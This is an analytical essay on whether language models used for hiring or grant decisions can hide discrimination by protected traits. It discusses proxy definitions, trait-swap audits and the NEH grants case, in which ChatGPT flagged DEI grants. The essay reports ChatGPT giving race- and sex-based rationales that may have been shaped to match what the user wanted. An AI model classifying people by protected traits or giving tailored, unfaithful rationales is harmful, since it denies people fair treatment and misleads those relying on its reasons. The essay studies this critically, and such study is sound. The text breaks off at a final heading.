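# Whether language-model decisions can hide discrimination by proxy

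## The argument that a model can hide what a written rule would show

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies to base certain decisions on a protected trait such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. If an organisation breaks this law through an explicit rule, meaning a written criterion that anyone can read and apply by hand, the rule itself is evidence. Some organisations now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to make the same decisions. According to the concealment argument, a model hides reliance on a protected trait that an explicit rule would expose, an effect critics often call laundering.

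An employer who wants to shorten a list of 1,000 applicants could search the résumés for the phrase "women's college" and reject every one that contains it. Or it could give each résumé to a language model, ask "Is this applicant likely to stay five years? Yes or no.", and reject everyone who gets a "No". The search rule lets through every woman who studied somewhere else, but a lawyer who obtains it can see at once what it does. The question given to the model mentions only how long people stay, which employers have ordinary reasons to care about.

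A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. A prompt is the text that a user gives it to continue or answer. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge described ChatGPT as a tool that "generates text in response to user prompts" (McMahon, 2026). Here the prompt is the résumé plus the employer's question. The model converts the prompt into numbers and uses billions of learned weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word. If "No" is much more likely than "Yes", the program prints "No". Any word in the résumé can shift those probabilities, and nobody writes down a list of criteria.

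US law has two main categories for what might be wrong with the result. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, which a plaintiff generally has to prove by showing intent or an explicit classification. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has unjustified unequal effects on a protected group. Some statutes, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, prohibit disparate impact even without proof of intent.

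If the employer chose its question because it expected the model to weed out women, that is disparate treatment. If it did not expect this, but the model answered "No" for 300 of 500 women and 200 of 500 men, the natural complaint is disparate impact. The dispute is then whether the question serves the job well enough to justify the gap.

### Traits in text that never names them

Deleting names and pronouns from the résumés would not necessarily keep sex out of the decision. Other details also indicate sex, and any of them can become a proxy, a feature that is not itself a protected trait but stands in for one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives examples that predate language models. In 2009, researchers could predict which Facebook users were gay from the share of their friends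 who said they were gay. The retailer Target reportedly calculated a pregnancy score from purchases of about 25 products.

Résumés are full of such details. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could infer an applicant's ethnicity and gender from them, using Singapore as the setting. They generated 100 résumés without names and added a short section at the end of each, listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. They varied that section to make 4,000 versions, each suggesting one of four ethnicities and one of two genders, while keeping the qualifications the same. The models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong labels and missed cases, were between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender.

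Ethnicity could be inferred almost entirely from one clue, while gender had to be inferred from several weaker ones. For ethnicity, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with every marker present and 0.130 with all markers removed, including languages. For gender, the same model scored 0.474 when given only languages, 0.774 once Tan and colleagues added activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. An employer who removes the single most revealing line may therefore hide one trait but do little to hide another.

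These scores are probably higher than ordinary résumés would produce, because the researchers picked stereotypical markers (baking pastries for women, building custom PCs for men). Humans can also make these inferences. Thirty-two volunteers who saw all the markers scored 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity. A recruiter who reads the same résumé and wonders about the next five years can make the same guess and not mention it. The concealment argument is based on comparing the model with a written rule, and comparing it with a human recruiter might lead to a different conclusion.

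Proxies are likely to turn up in answers to the employer's question. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes a company called Evolv that built a tool to predict which workers would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance could also track race, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept it. Evolv could drop distance because it had a list of factors that included it, but an employer who asks a language model about the next five years has no such list.

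### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the concealment argument runs:

1. An explicit rule exposes its own criterion.
2. A model given a neutral question can infer a protected trait and use it in its answer.
3. That use leaves no readable record.
4. Those who must prove reliance on the trait therefore fail.

If all four hold, the employer who replaces the search for "women's college" with the question about five years can keep turning women away. Neither a court nor an auditor will be able to show it, and the employer may not be able to find out either.

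The "can" in the list means only that some model could use sex in answering some neutral question. A rejected applicant needs to know whether this model did so, with this question, on these 1,000 résumés. The "therefore" rests on the assumption that proof of discrimination has to come from something a person can read, such as a rule, a memo or a stated reason. If courts also accept proof from the pattern of outcomes, the missing record makes a case harder to prove but not impossible.

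A model might also be able to infer a trait without using it in a decision. When prompted, it might infer that an applicant is probably a woman, yet still give the same answer about the next five years as it would for a man. The accuracy scores from Singapore measure only how well a model infers the trait.

### Three things called laundering

The money-laundering metaphor is older than the current models. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski used it in a talk at a conference in Berkeley, which circulated as *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias* (Ceglowski, 2016). Three years later, in words that Willison (2019) posted, he called machine learning in lending both "a form of money laundering for bias" and "a way to blame mathematical algorithms". These are separate accusations. An organisation might hide the basis for a decision, deliberately or not, or it might deny that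 the decision was its own.

Masking is deliberate discrimination through criteria chosen to look neutral. An employer who wants fewer women might choose a question about staying five years because they suspect it will screen women out. Barocas and Selbst discussed masking in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article first posted in 2014 that became a standard reference on the subject. They discussed it again in their testimony, where they thought it needed less attention than unintended discrimination. Most employment discrimination was already hard to prove, they reasoned, so a prejudiced employer had little to gain from a complex and costly disguise.

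Masking now takes less effort than that reasoning assumed. In 2015 it meant assembling data and building a predictive model, whereas the employer here types one sentence. Masking still takes some knowledge, though. An employer who wants to be sure that the question screens out women has to test it on some résumés, and those tests may leave traces.

Perhaps more often, nobody intends to discriminate. The employer wants people who will stay, asks about that in good faith, and never learns that the answers partly track sex. Barocas and Selbst worried mainly about this kind of discrimination, which they observed is "unusually hard" to trace to its source or explain to a court. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort its applications, basing it on past admissions decisions. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background,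 as the human selectors had apparently done. A general-purpose language model learns from far more than one institution's files, so an employer who uses one may introduce biases that were absent from its own past decisions.

Shifting blame differs from hiding because it can happen openly. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham define the wrong through an example that involves no computer. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid a quarrel, the chair appoints a committee whose members are sure to vote for abolition, then tells protesters that the committee decided.

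On their definition, someone launders agency when they are morally responsible for a matter, bring in another person or process that helps cause the outcome, and present that process as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the task. Doing so must also obscure how much of the outcome was their own doing, so that they fail to account for it properly. An employer who only tells a rejected applicant "the system assessed you objectively" comes close to meeting all these conditions. An employer who says "we chose that question and we stand by the results" does not meet them, no matter how skewed the results are.

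Blame can therefore be shifted without hiding a trait. Everyone may agree that sex or race affected the decision and still disagree about who is responsible for it. The National Law Review interprets part of the government's defence in the humanities grants case as an attempt to make ChatGPT the scapegoat. The four premises describe only masking and unnoticed reliance. These two look identical from outside, but the law treats them very differently because only masking involves an intent to discriminate.

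### What would refute each premise

A written rule that mentions "women's college" plainly exposes its reliance on sex, but the premise would fail as a general claim if written rules often concealed reliance on a trait as well as models do. If the employer rejects everyone who lives more than twenty miles away, anyone can read the criterion, but only someone who also knows where people of different races live can see its connection with race. Cases in which organisations relied on readable, neutral-looking rules for years before anyone noticed or proved such a connection would count against the premise and narrow the advantage that the argument gives to rules over models.

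Experiments can test whether models use a trait or merely infer it. The standard method is a trait-swap test, an audit that changes only a signal of the trait and compares the decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is a large example, with 24,024 matched pairs of Black and White résumés for each model. It reports a callback gap, the percentage of "yes" answers for the White versions minus the percentage for the Black ones. Gaps that stayed at zero across many models and many neutral questions would be strong evidence against the premise. The gaps would have to be zero for indirect cues as well as for names, since a model could ignore a first name and still react to a hobby.

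Tan and colleagues ran an indirect test. They had 18 models choose between each marked résumé and its unmarked original. Averaged over the models, the win rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. A marker such as a robotics club could indicate skill as well as gender. To partly address this, the researchers ran a version in which only the stated language differed, for jobs with no language requirement, and the Chinese-associated résumé won most often in all four models they tried. They present their figures as a measure of how models react to conspicuous cues, not as rates of discrimination in actual hiring.

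One objection to this argument is that a model's use of a trait can leave a readable record. Employers can ask a model for a reason along with its "Yes" or "No", and sometimes the reason names the trait, as it did for many of the grants in the case that McMahon decided. A one-word "No" provides no such evidence, and a printed reason settles the matter only if it reports the factors that in fact changed the decision. But a record can also be made afterwards. Someone who has the résumé, the question and the same version of the model can run the decision again with "women's college" changed to "college" and see whether the answer changes. No one can do this with a recruiter's past decision. If such reruns prove reliable, the premise that no readable record exists holds only for organisations that didn't keep these materials.

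The last premise, that those who must prove reliance fail, is about courts and regulators more than about software, so decided cases bear on it most directly. One plaintiff who won without any readable statement of the criterion would refute it as a universal claim. Testing the milder version, that people lose more often against a model than against a written rule, would require comparing many disputes. Disparate impact matters most here because none of its steps, as Barocas and Selbst set them out, requires anyone to know why the model printed "No". The plaintiff first shows a disproportionate effect, the employer then argues business necessity, and the plaintiff may answer that a less discriminatory practice was available.

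To show that a model uses a protected trait, the argument's defenders need something like a trait-swap test. A plaintiff could take the same test to court, which would also weaken the claim that the model hides discrimination. Defenders can answer that researchers test models in general, while a plaintiff needs the exact question, the version of the model and the 1,000 résumés, all of which the employer holds.

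## A test in court: the humanities grants cancelled with keywords and ChatGPT

In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. The NEH is a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar fields. The plaintiffs in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* obtained the question put to the language model, the files and the answers, which is the evidence a rejected job applicant would need. The case also allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same official screened the same files with an explicit rule and then with a language model. On 7 May 2026 McMahon, a federal district judge in New York, found no material fact in dispute and ruled for the grantees without a trial. Discrimination by protected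 traits was one of her three independent grounds.

### Two passes over the same files

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or "N/A" connection with DEI and related subjects. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office the president had created to cut spending, took over the review. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government or grant-making. They worked from the short project descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet and did not read the applications.

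Fox started by searching the grant descriptions for terms on a list headed "Detection Codes". By 12 March, when he first met the agency's leaders, he had done this search and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The list included terms for groups of people, such as "gay", "tribal" and "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color), and for ideas, such as "solidarity", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He later testified that he had run the list through every description the agency gave him. His "craziest" grants included a book on prison activism around HIV and AIDS, and a virtual-reality visit to Mesa Verde National Park guided by Native American voices.

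Next he looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT grant descriptions with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt called for a factual response of fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. ACLS (2026), the lead plaintiff, counted 1,162 descriptions in its list of court exhibits. The list also includes the prompt's last sentence, which banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". McMahon's opinion omits that sentence.

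Fox never defined DEI for ChatGPT, and he admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to keep ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race, he said under oath that he had not.

He saved the answers in a spreadsheet, with the explanations in a "Rationale" column. One grant would have paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people in the years after the American Civil War. ChatGPT answered yes, saying that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights." It wrote of another grant: "This project focuses on the history and experiences of a Black community." It also answered yes for a third project, writing that it "aims to restore the legacy of a marginalized woman writer."

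Other answers are hard to connect with any disadvantaged group. ChatGPT also answered yes for digitising old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, an edition of surviving Roman laws, the repair of a house from Albany's Dutch colonial period, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The rationale for the plastics history is about 175 characters long and begins with "This description", so either the answer broke two of the prompt's instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt.

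Fox copied the rationales into the lists he used to select grants for cancellation and combined them with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as related to DEI and cancelled for that reason alone, though she did not say how many were identified that way because of ChatGPT. DOGE cancelled the others because they dated from the Biden administration. Only about 40 grants from those years survived, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

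The law gave the decision to the agency's chair. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, received the lists, but nobody told him where the rationales came from. He testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was suitable for the job. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The letters said the projects no longer fitted the agency's "needs and priorities" and referred to the president's agenda, but not to DEI, keywords or ChatGPT.

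### Three grounds, one of them about protected traits

McMahon ruled on statutory grounds that DOGE's cancellations had no legal effect, because Congress gave authority over these grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. This ruling did not depend on how Fox picked the grants.

The free-speech ruling applied the First Amendment rule that the government may not take away a benefit because it dislikes the views the recipient expresses. McMahon held that these grants support private expression, not the government's own message, and that DEI is a viewpoint, roughly that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. The government had conceded that it cancelled grants because of their perceived relation to DEI. McMahon also found that the government had penalised grantees for their perceived association with the previous administration.

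For the free speech claim, it was enough that officials perceived a grant as involving DEI. The government argued that a court would have to check whether each project really did. McMahon replied that the label, correct or not, led to the cancellation. A whaling museum could therefore win on free speech even though, as she remarked, its exhibit had no plausible connection with DEI.

Equal protection is the ground that concerns protected traits. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to discriminate by race and certain other traits, and McMahon listed three ways a government can do so: using an express classification, applying a neutral policy in an intentionally discriminatory way, or adopting a neutral policy that has unequal effects and a discriminatory purpose. She placed this case under express classification, where the test is the same whatever the government's exact motive.

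Courts apply strict scrutiny to classifications by race, ethnicity, national origin and religion. The government must show a compelling interest and a measure narrowly tailored to serve it. For classifications by sex, it must show an important objective and a substantial connection between the classification and that objective. Federal courts in New York also apply heightened scrutiny to classifications by sexual orientation. In McMahon's view, the government made no serious attempt to meet any of these standards.

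She found express classifications in both of Fox's passes. Fox had picked out grants using keywords that named ethnic groups and sexual orientations. She also found that hundreds of ChatGPT's rationales relied solely on a protected trait, including the one for the Colfax documentary. Fox had endorsed that rationale in his testimony, answering "It's focused on a singular race" when a lawyer asked him why the film counted as DEI.

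One of the government's two main replies was that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that he had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. McMahon applied the same reasoning to equal protection, writing that once the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

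The court clearly rejected laundering in the sense of shifting blame, although a district court's ruling does not bind other courts. The ruling also depends on the fact that officials adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale. An official who had overruled ChatGPT on a fifth of the grants would have had a stronger argument.

The government also argued that the court should apply rational-basis review, a lenient test under which a measure stands if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. It denied that it had terminated grants "through classifications based on protected characteristics", and said its purposes were to follow the priorities of an elected administration, reward merit, end preferential treatment and reduce waste. McMahon thought the evidence plainly contradicted the denial. She added that the cancellations would fail even the lenient test, because a project's focus on Black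 people or on women doesn't measure merit or waste. DOGE also hadn't compared the merit of the grants before cancelling them.

### What the saved record proved

The concealment argument's third premise, that a model's use of a trait leaves no readable record, was false in this case. The prompt, the descriptions and the answers all survived. For individual grants, the model's record was more damaging than the keyword list, because each ChatGPT rationale gave a reason for cancelling that particular project, which a lawyer could read aloud to the man who had used it. A match on "tribal" shows only that the word appeared in a description.

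The keyword list is easier to criticise as a whole than ChatGPT's answers. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, points out in its summary of *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that DOGE ran no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". Anyone can confirm this by reading the list. But because "DEI" was left undefined, someone has to look at ChatGPT's answers or run new examples to learn how it treated projects about white communities. Its answers are mixed, and it did flag the Dutch colonial house.

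The case also undercuts the first premise, that an explicit rule exposes its own criterion, because a rule does so only to people who have a copy. When the court first required the government to produce its records, the government handed over 27 documents that mentioned neither the keywords nor ChatGPT, and said they were complete. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to supplement them and allowed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The keyword list and the prompt both stayed hidden until that order brought out about 3,700 more documents.

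Some evidence was still lost because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions, but McMahon refused, partly because they had already won without the messages. They were able to win without them because Fox kept his work in spreadsheets. If he had typed each question into a chat window and noted only which grants to cancel, the plaintiffs might have had little evidence beyond his memory.

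The timing of the claims suggests that the equal-protection ruling depended heavily on these files. In 2025, before the ChatGPT evidence came out, McMahon granted a preliminary injunction because the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech. They added their equal-protection claims later, after discovery had ended.

The case is a weaker test of the second premise, which is about neutral questions, such as whether an applicant will stay five years. "DEI" is an idea about how institutions treat groups, so answers to a question about it are likely to mention race and sex. Fox also had little reason to disguise what he was doing. Presidential orders required agencies to end DEI grants, and in May 2025 DOGE boasted on X that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Someone engaged in masking would be unlikely to ask the model for written reasons and keep them in a column.

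### If ChatGPT had answered only yes or no

If Fox had told ChatGPT to answer with one word and no explanation, the statutory ruling would have been the same, because it was based on emails and testimony about who was in charge. The free-speech ruling would probably have been the same too, because the prompt itself named the disfavoured viewpoint and the government conceded that DEI was the basis for the cancellations.

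The equal protection claim would have been harder to prove. The keyword list would still count as an express classification on McMahon's reasoning, but the government could have argued that the list was only a first look and that ChatGPT later selected many of the grants by a different criterion. For those grants, the plaintiffs' evidence would have been up to 1,162 descriptions, each marked "Yes" or "No".

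They could use such a table to look for similar projects that got different answers. In McMahon's example, ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a Texas programme in which veterans and others would discuss war literature. She concluded that the difference was race. The explanations make that conclusion much easier to accept. ChatGPT wrote approvingly of recognising the "contributions and experiences of Chinese American veterans" in the first case, and wrote "This initiative focuses on veterans" in the second. Without these explanations, a sceptic could say that the projects differed in other ways, since one honoured people's service and the other was a reading group.

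A trait-swap test would address that objection. Someone could delete "Chinese American" from the first description, resubmit it and see whether the answer changed. McMahon cites no such test, and the plaintiffs hardly needed one because they had the rationales. In the one-word scenario, the test would have been their best evidence about individual grants, if they could still use the version of ChatGPT that Fox had used and it gave stable answers.

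They could also count how often ChatGPT said yes to projects about minority groups and to other projects. A much higher rate for the first group would suggest that it relied on the trait. But ChatGPT also marked Roman law, the Boston Pops and the plastics industry "Yes", so the government's lawyers could argue that the filter caught almost anything in the humanities. McMahon did use such patterns as supporting evidence. For instance, the government seemed to have cancelled every grant about Indigenous Americans while keeping projects on Victorian poets and a German theologian. But a case built on patterns alone looks less like an express classification. It would probably move towards her third category, in which the plaintiffs have to prove a discriminatory purpose as well as unequal effects.

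Fox's testimony might have shown the purpose. His remark about "a singular race" came in an exchange about ChatGPT's assessment of the Colfax film. Lawyers could have asked him about the film without that assessment, and he might have given the same answer. A more careful witness would have said that the model answered "Yes" and that he knew nothing more.

The plaintiffs would therefore have had a weaker equal-protection claim, though hardly a hopeless one. A job applicant rejected over the five-year question would be in a worse position than they were, because there would be no keyword list or loaded term in the prompt to cite as evidence, and the employer would be unlikely to concede anything.

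The rationales are uncertain evidence about ChatGPT itself. Fox's format put the verdict first, so the written explanation played no part in reaching it. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to match. If she was right, some of the rationales may not be faithful explanations. Her ruling did not need them to be. Fox had pasted them into his lists and defended several under oath, so they were good evidence of the grounds on which the government acted.

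### Projects about a group and people who belong to it

One objection to the equal-protection ruling is that Fox sorted projects by subject, not people by trait. A white film-maker would have lost a grant for the Colfax documentary, while a Black scholar editing George Washington's papers would have kept theirs. Equal protection is a right of persons, and the passage McMahon quotes near the end of her analysis describes the injury as unequal treatment of a person "because of his or her race".

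The government came close to making this point when it denied using protected characteristics to classify grants. McMahon answered with evidence that race was one of Fox's criteria. That evidence shows that the race of the people in a project mattered, but not that the grantee's race did, and she did not treat the two as separate questions. This looks like the part of her equal-protection reasoning most vulnerable on appeal.

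A reply could draw on her opinion, which quotes an earlier Supreme Court decision under which laws classifying by race are presumed to reflect "prejudice and antipathy" towards the burdened group. Disqualifying a history because it is about Black people could express that attitude, whoever wrote it. Her finding that the cancellations were irrational even under the lenient test also helps, because it does not depend on whose trait was involved. And sometimes the grantee and the subject are closely linked, as with the WWII Chinese American GI Project, which had planned the talks on veterans.

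Another possible reply is that people who study a group often belong to it. If that were true of these grantees, a project's subject would have been a proxy for the grantee's own membership in the group. Showing this would require figures on who held the grants, and McMahon relied on none.

The objection is much weaker outside grant-making. A résumé that mentions a women's college describes the applicant, so an employer who rejects it because of the college is sorting people. Even if the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, accepted the distinction between projects and people, it would do little to help the employer in the five-year example.

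### The University of California grants and the appeals

In a parallel case in California, *Thakur v. Trump*, the known method was an explicit rule. Six University of California researchers sued in June 2025 over cancelled research grants. In July 2026, federal agencies admitted in signed court filings that they had screened grants at the university using keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19, the Associated Press reported in *White House admits it used keywords related to diversity, gender and COVID-19* (2026). The agencies had ended more than a thousand grants there, worth nearly $2 billion.

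The admission came about thirteen months after the researchers sued. In the humanities case, which began a month earlier, ACLS was able to publish Fox's keyword list and his ChatGPT prompt in March 2026. Two lawsuits in different courts are a small sample, but the explicit rule did not come to light any sooner.

The admission also did not settle why officials had searched for those keywords. The researchers' lawyers said that it proved three constitutional violations: the agencies had targeted politically disfavoured research, singled out Energy Department grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris, and failed to spend money as Congress required. None of these is a claim of discrimination by race or sex, although some of the keywords related to gender. According to The Dispute Index's summary in *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026), the government says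 it ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities. Both accounts could be true, since an agency might use keywords to find such grants. A readable list of keywords therefore proves which words officials looked for, but not their reasons for choosing them.

The researchers asked the judge to rule without a trial, and she scheduled a hearing for 20 October. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal of an earlier, preliminary order in the same case, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). The Court gave no opinion, and no justice noted a dissent. The refusal leaves in place a 26 May ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. That court held that the agencies had likely violated the First Amendment by ending grants over perceived viewpoints,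 and it sent the researchers' administrative-law claims to a different court.

A refusal to hear a case is not a decision on its merits. Because this case concerned free speech, the refusal gives some indirect support to McMahon's free-speech ruling, in which she relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion in *Thakur* for the idea that DEI is a viewpoint. The refusal has no bearing on whether a keyword list or a ChatGPT rationale is a classification by race.

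According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, the Second Circuit is still considering that question in the humanities case. The judges could uphold the grantees' win on free-speech or statutory grounds without reaching equal protection. If they relied on free speech, they might also endorse McMahon's refusal to treat ChatGPT as a separate actor, because she first made that point in her free-speech analysis. But a ruling on either ground alone would leave open whether an agency that adopts a model's trait-based rationale has expressly classified by that trait.

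## What makes a feature a proxy for a protected trait

Fox's keywords and ChatGPT's rationales named racial and sexual groups, so McMahon could find a classification without deciding what counts as a proxy. When an employer asks a language model only whether applicants will stay five years, the record names no such group. Anyone who suspects that the answers depend on sex has to identify something else in the résumés and show that it is a proxy for sex. Lawyers and computer scientists have defined "proxy" in several ways, and the definitions give conflicting results even in simple cases.

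Suppose the 1,000 résumés come from 500 women and 500 men, and 40 of the women list a women's college. If the language model answers "No" for most of those 40, is listing a women's college a proxy for sex?

### Prediction in one direction or both

Under the loosest definition, any feature that correlates with a trait is a proxy for it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compiles this and competing definitions and tests each against counterexamples. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that someone who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using a proxy for race. Correlations also change with the population. A feature might correlate with a trait in the United States as a whole and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia as a whole, and it is unclear which population should count for hiring software sold worldwide.

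The college is a proxy by this standard, but it doesn't look like a strong one. Everyone who attended is a woman, yet 460 of the 500 women studied elsewhere. The correlation between attendance and sex is therefore only about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, set a stricter standard. The proxy and the trait must predict each other, and the proxy must influence the decision. They require prediction in both directions because a large enough set of features will reveal almost any trait, so banning everything that reveals a protected trait would rule out most machine learning.

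The college fails the first part. It reveals sex, but knowing that an applicant is a woman is little help in guessing where she studied. Tschantz gives a similar example from a gym with separate locker rooms. A locker number reveals its user's sex, but nobody could guess the number from the user's sex. Datta and colleagues would say that the locker room is the proxy, and that a program can work out the room from the number. In the same way, the college would be an input from which a model might calculate an applicant's sex.

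A feature x influences a decision f if there are two values, x₁ and x₂, and some setting y of everything else, for which f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y). For example, if changing "women's college" to "college" turns even one "No" into a "Yes", the phrase influences the decision.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with banks that use zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. A bank that lends only in the white zip codes is using a proxy for race, while a bank that lends in one white and one Black zip code is not, even though it has the same data. In another example, the bank favours the white zip codes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Few of them will accept, but the extra offers remove the correlation between race and offers, so counting offers alone would not reveal the proxy.

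Datta and colleagues read that bank's program to look for an intermediate step that sorts people by race. They also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of natural conditions. This supports the argument that language models can hide proxy discrimination. Datta and colleagues applied their method to decision trees, random forests and logistic regression, whose steps an analyst can read in the program. A large language model has no comparable list of steps, and an employer who rents access to one usually can't inspect its weights at all.

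### Capacity and use

Other definitions make the model easier to examine. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) builds on Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity, which is how well a feature could recreate the trait, and proxy use, which is whether the feature affects the result. Photographs of faces can reveal skin colour, but a program trained on them doesn't necessarily treat people differently because of it. The scores from the Singapore résumés measure only proxy capacity.

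Weerts and colleagues write about European law, where direct discrimination, the rough counterpart of disparate treatment, does not require intent. It covers the use of a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected trait. Courts in the United Kingdom have read this to mean that everyone who loses out under the criterion must have the trait, although many people with the trait may be unaffected. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The court found direct discrimination because the only people who lost out were men, those aged 60 to 64.

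The women's college has this kind of link, since a rule against it can hurt only women. This is the opposite of the result under Datta and colleagues' definition, because here prediction in one direction is enough. If the college also significantly influenced the "No", the employer generally could not defend itself by showing that the question helps it keep staff.

The EU's court has been less strict about how closely a criterion must match a trait. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination on religious grounds, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues concede that the courts have set no reliable boundary. They suggest that the cases fit a counterfactual test, which is whether the person would have met the criterion but for the trait. The 40 graduates would not have met the criterion had they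 been men, because no man could have attended a college that admits only women.

It is fairly easy to test whether a model uses a single feature by rerunning the decision with that feature changed, so under this definition a model's use of a proxy may be easier to detect than a recruiter's.

Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a causal definition in 2017, which Tschantz discusses, as do Weerts and colleagues. It relies on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. A proxy is a variable downstream of the trait that the person drawing the graph chooses to label a proxy. Sex affects who can attend a women's college, so attendance at one can be labeled a proxy for sex. A model discriminates by proxy if setting attendance to a different value would change the prediction, once everything that attendance affects has changed too.

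Weerts and colleagues imagine a program for hiring software engineers that gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. If studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, changing their degree subject would also change their experience, and therefore their score. The program could then discriminate through degree subject while barely using it directly, and an auditor who edited only the degree subject would miss this.

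The causal definition excludes some features that most people would call proxies. In Tschantz's example, an employer wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs, so it asks whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. That willingness looks like a proxy for healthcare costs, even though health affects both and neither causes the other.

### The reason a feature predicts

The definitions so far don't explain why the college would help predict who will stay. That is the central question in Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). The paper defines proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so.

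Prince and Schwarcz describe a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it indicates a family history of those cancers, making it a proxy for genetic information. They think it is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers. Under their statistical test, membership is a proxy for genetic risk if it stops predicting claims once the analyst controls for genetic risk, and it is not a proxy for race if it predicts claims just as well after the analyst controls for race.

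An analyst can run the same check on invented records for the five-year question. Say that in an earlier group of 500 men and 500 women, 60% of the men and 50% of the women stayed five years, and that attending the women's college made no difference among women. Of the college's 40 graduates, 20 stayed (50%), compared with 530 of the other 960 people (about 55%). The graduates therefore seem slightly less likely to stay, but the difference disappears when the analyst compares them with other women, which shows that the college was a proxy for sex.

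But suppose the graduates had left more often than other women did, perhaps because the college was far away and many of them moved back. Even after the analyst controlled for sex, the college would still predict who left. Prince and Schwarcz would call this ordinary disparate impact, although it keeps women out of jobs just as before.

The check is unnecessary if the employer picks the feature in order to exclude women, since excluding them is what makes it useful to that employer. Prince and Schwarcz cite *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins*, a Supreme Court case about a worker whose employer fired him shortly before his pension rights became secure. The Court treated years of service as distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. It added that the result would differ if an employer targeted people by pension status because it assumed they were older.

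For unintended discrimination, the definition suits a program trained on a company's own staff records but is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model. An employer can ask the model the five-year question without having any record of who stayed, and without that record nobody can tell whether the college predicts anything, let alone why. The model may have learned a link between women and leaving jobs from its training text, but controlling for sex in the employer's data would not reveal it.

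### Length of credit history

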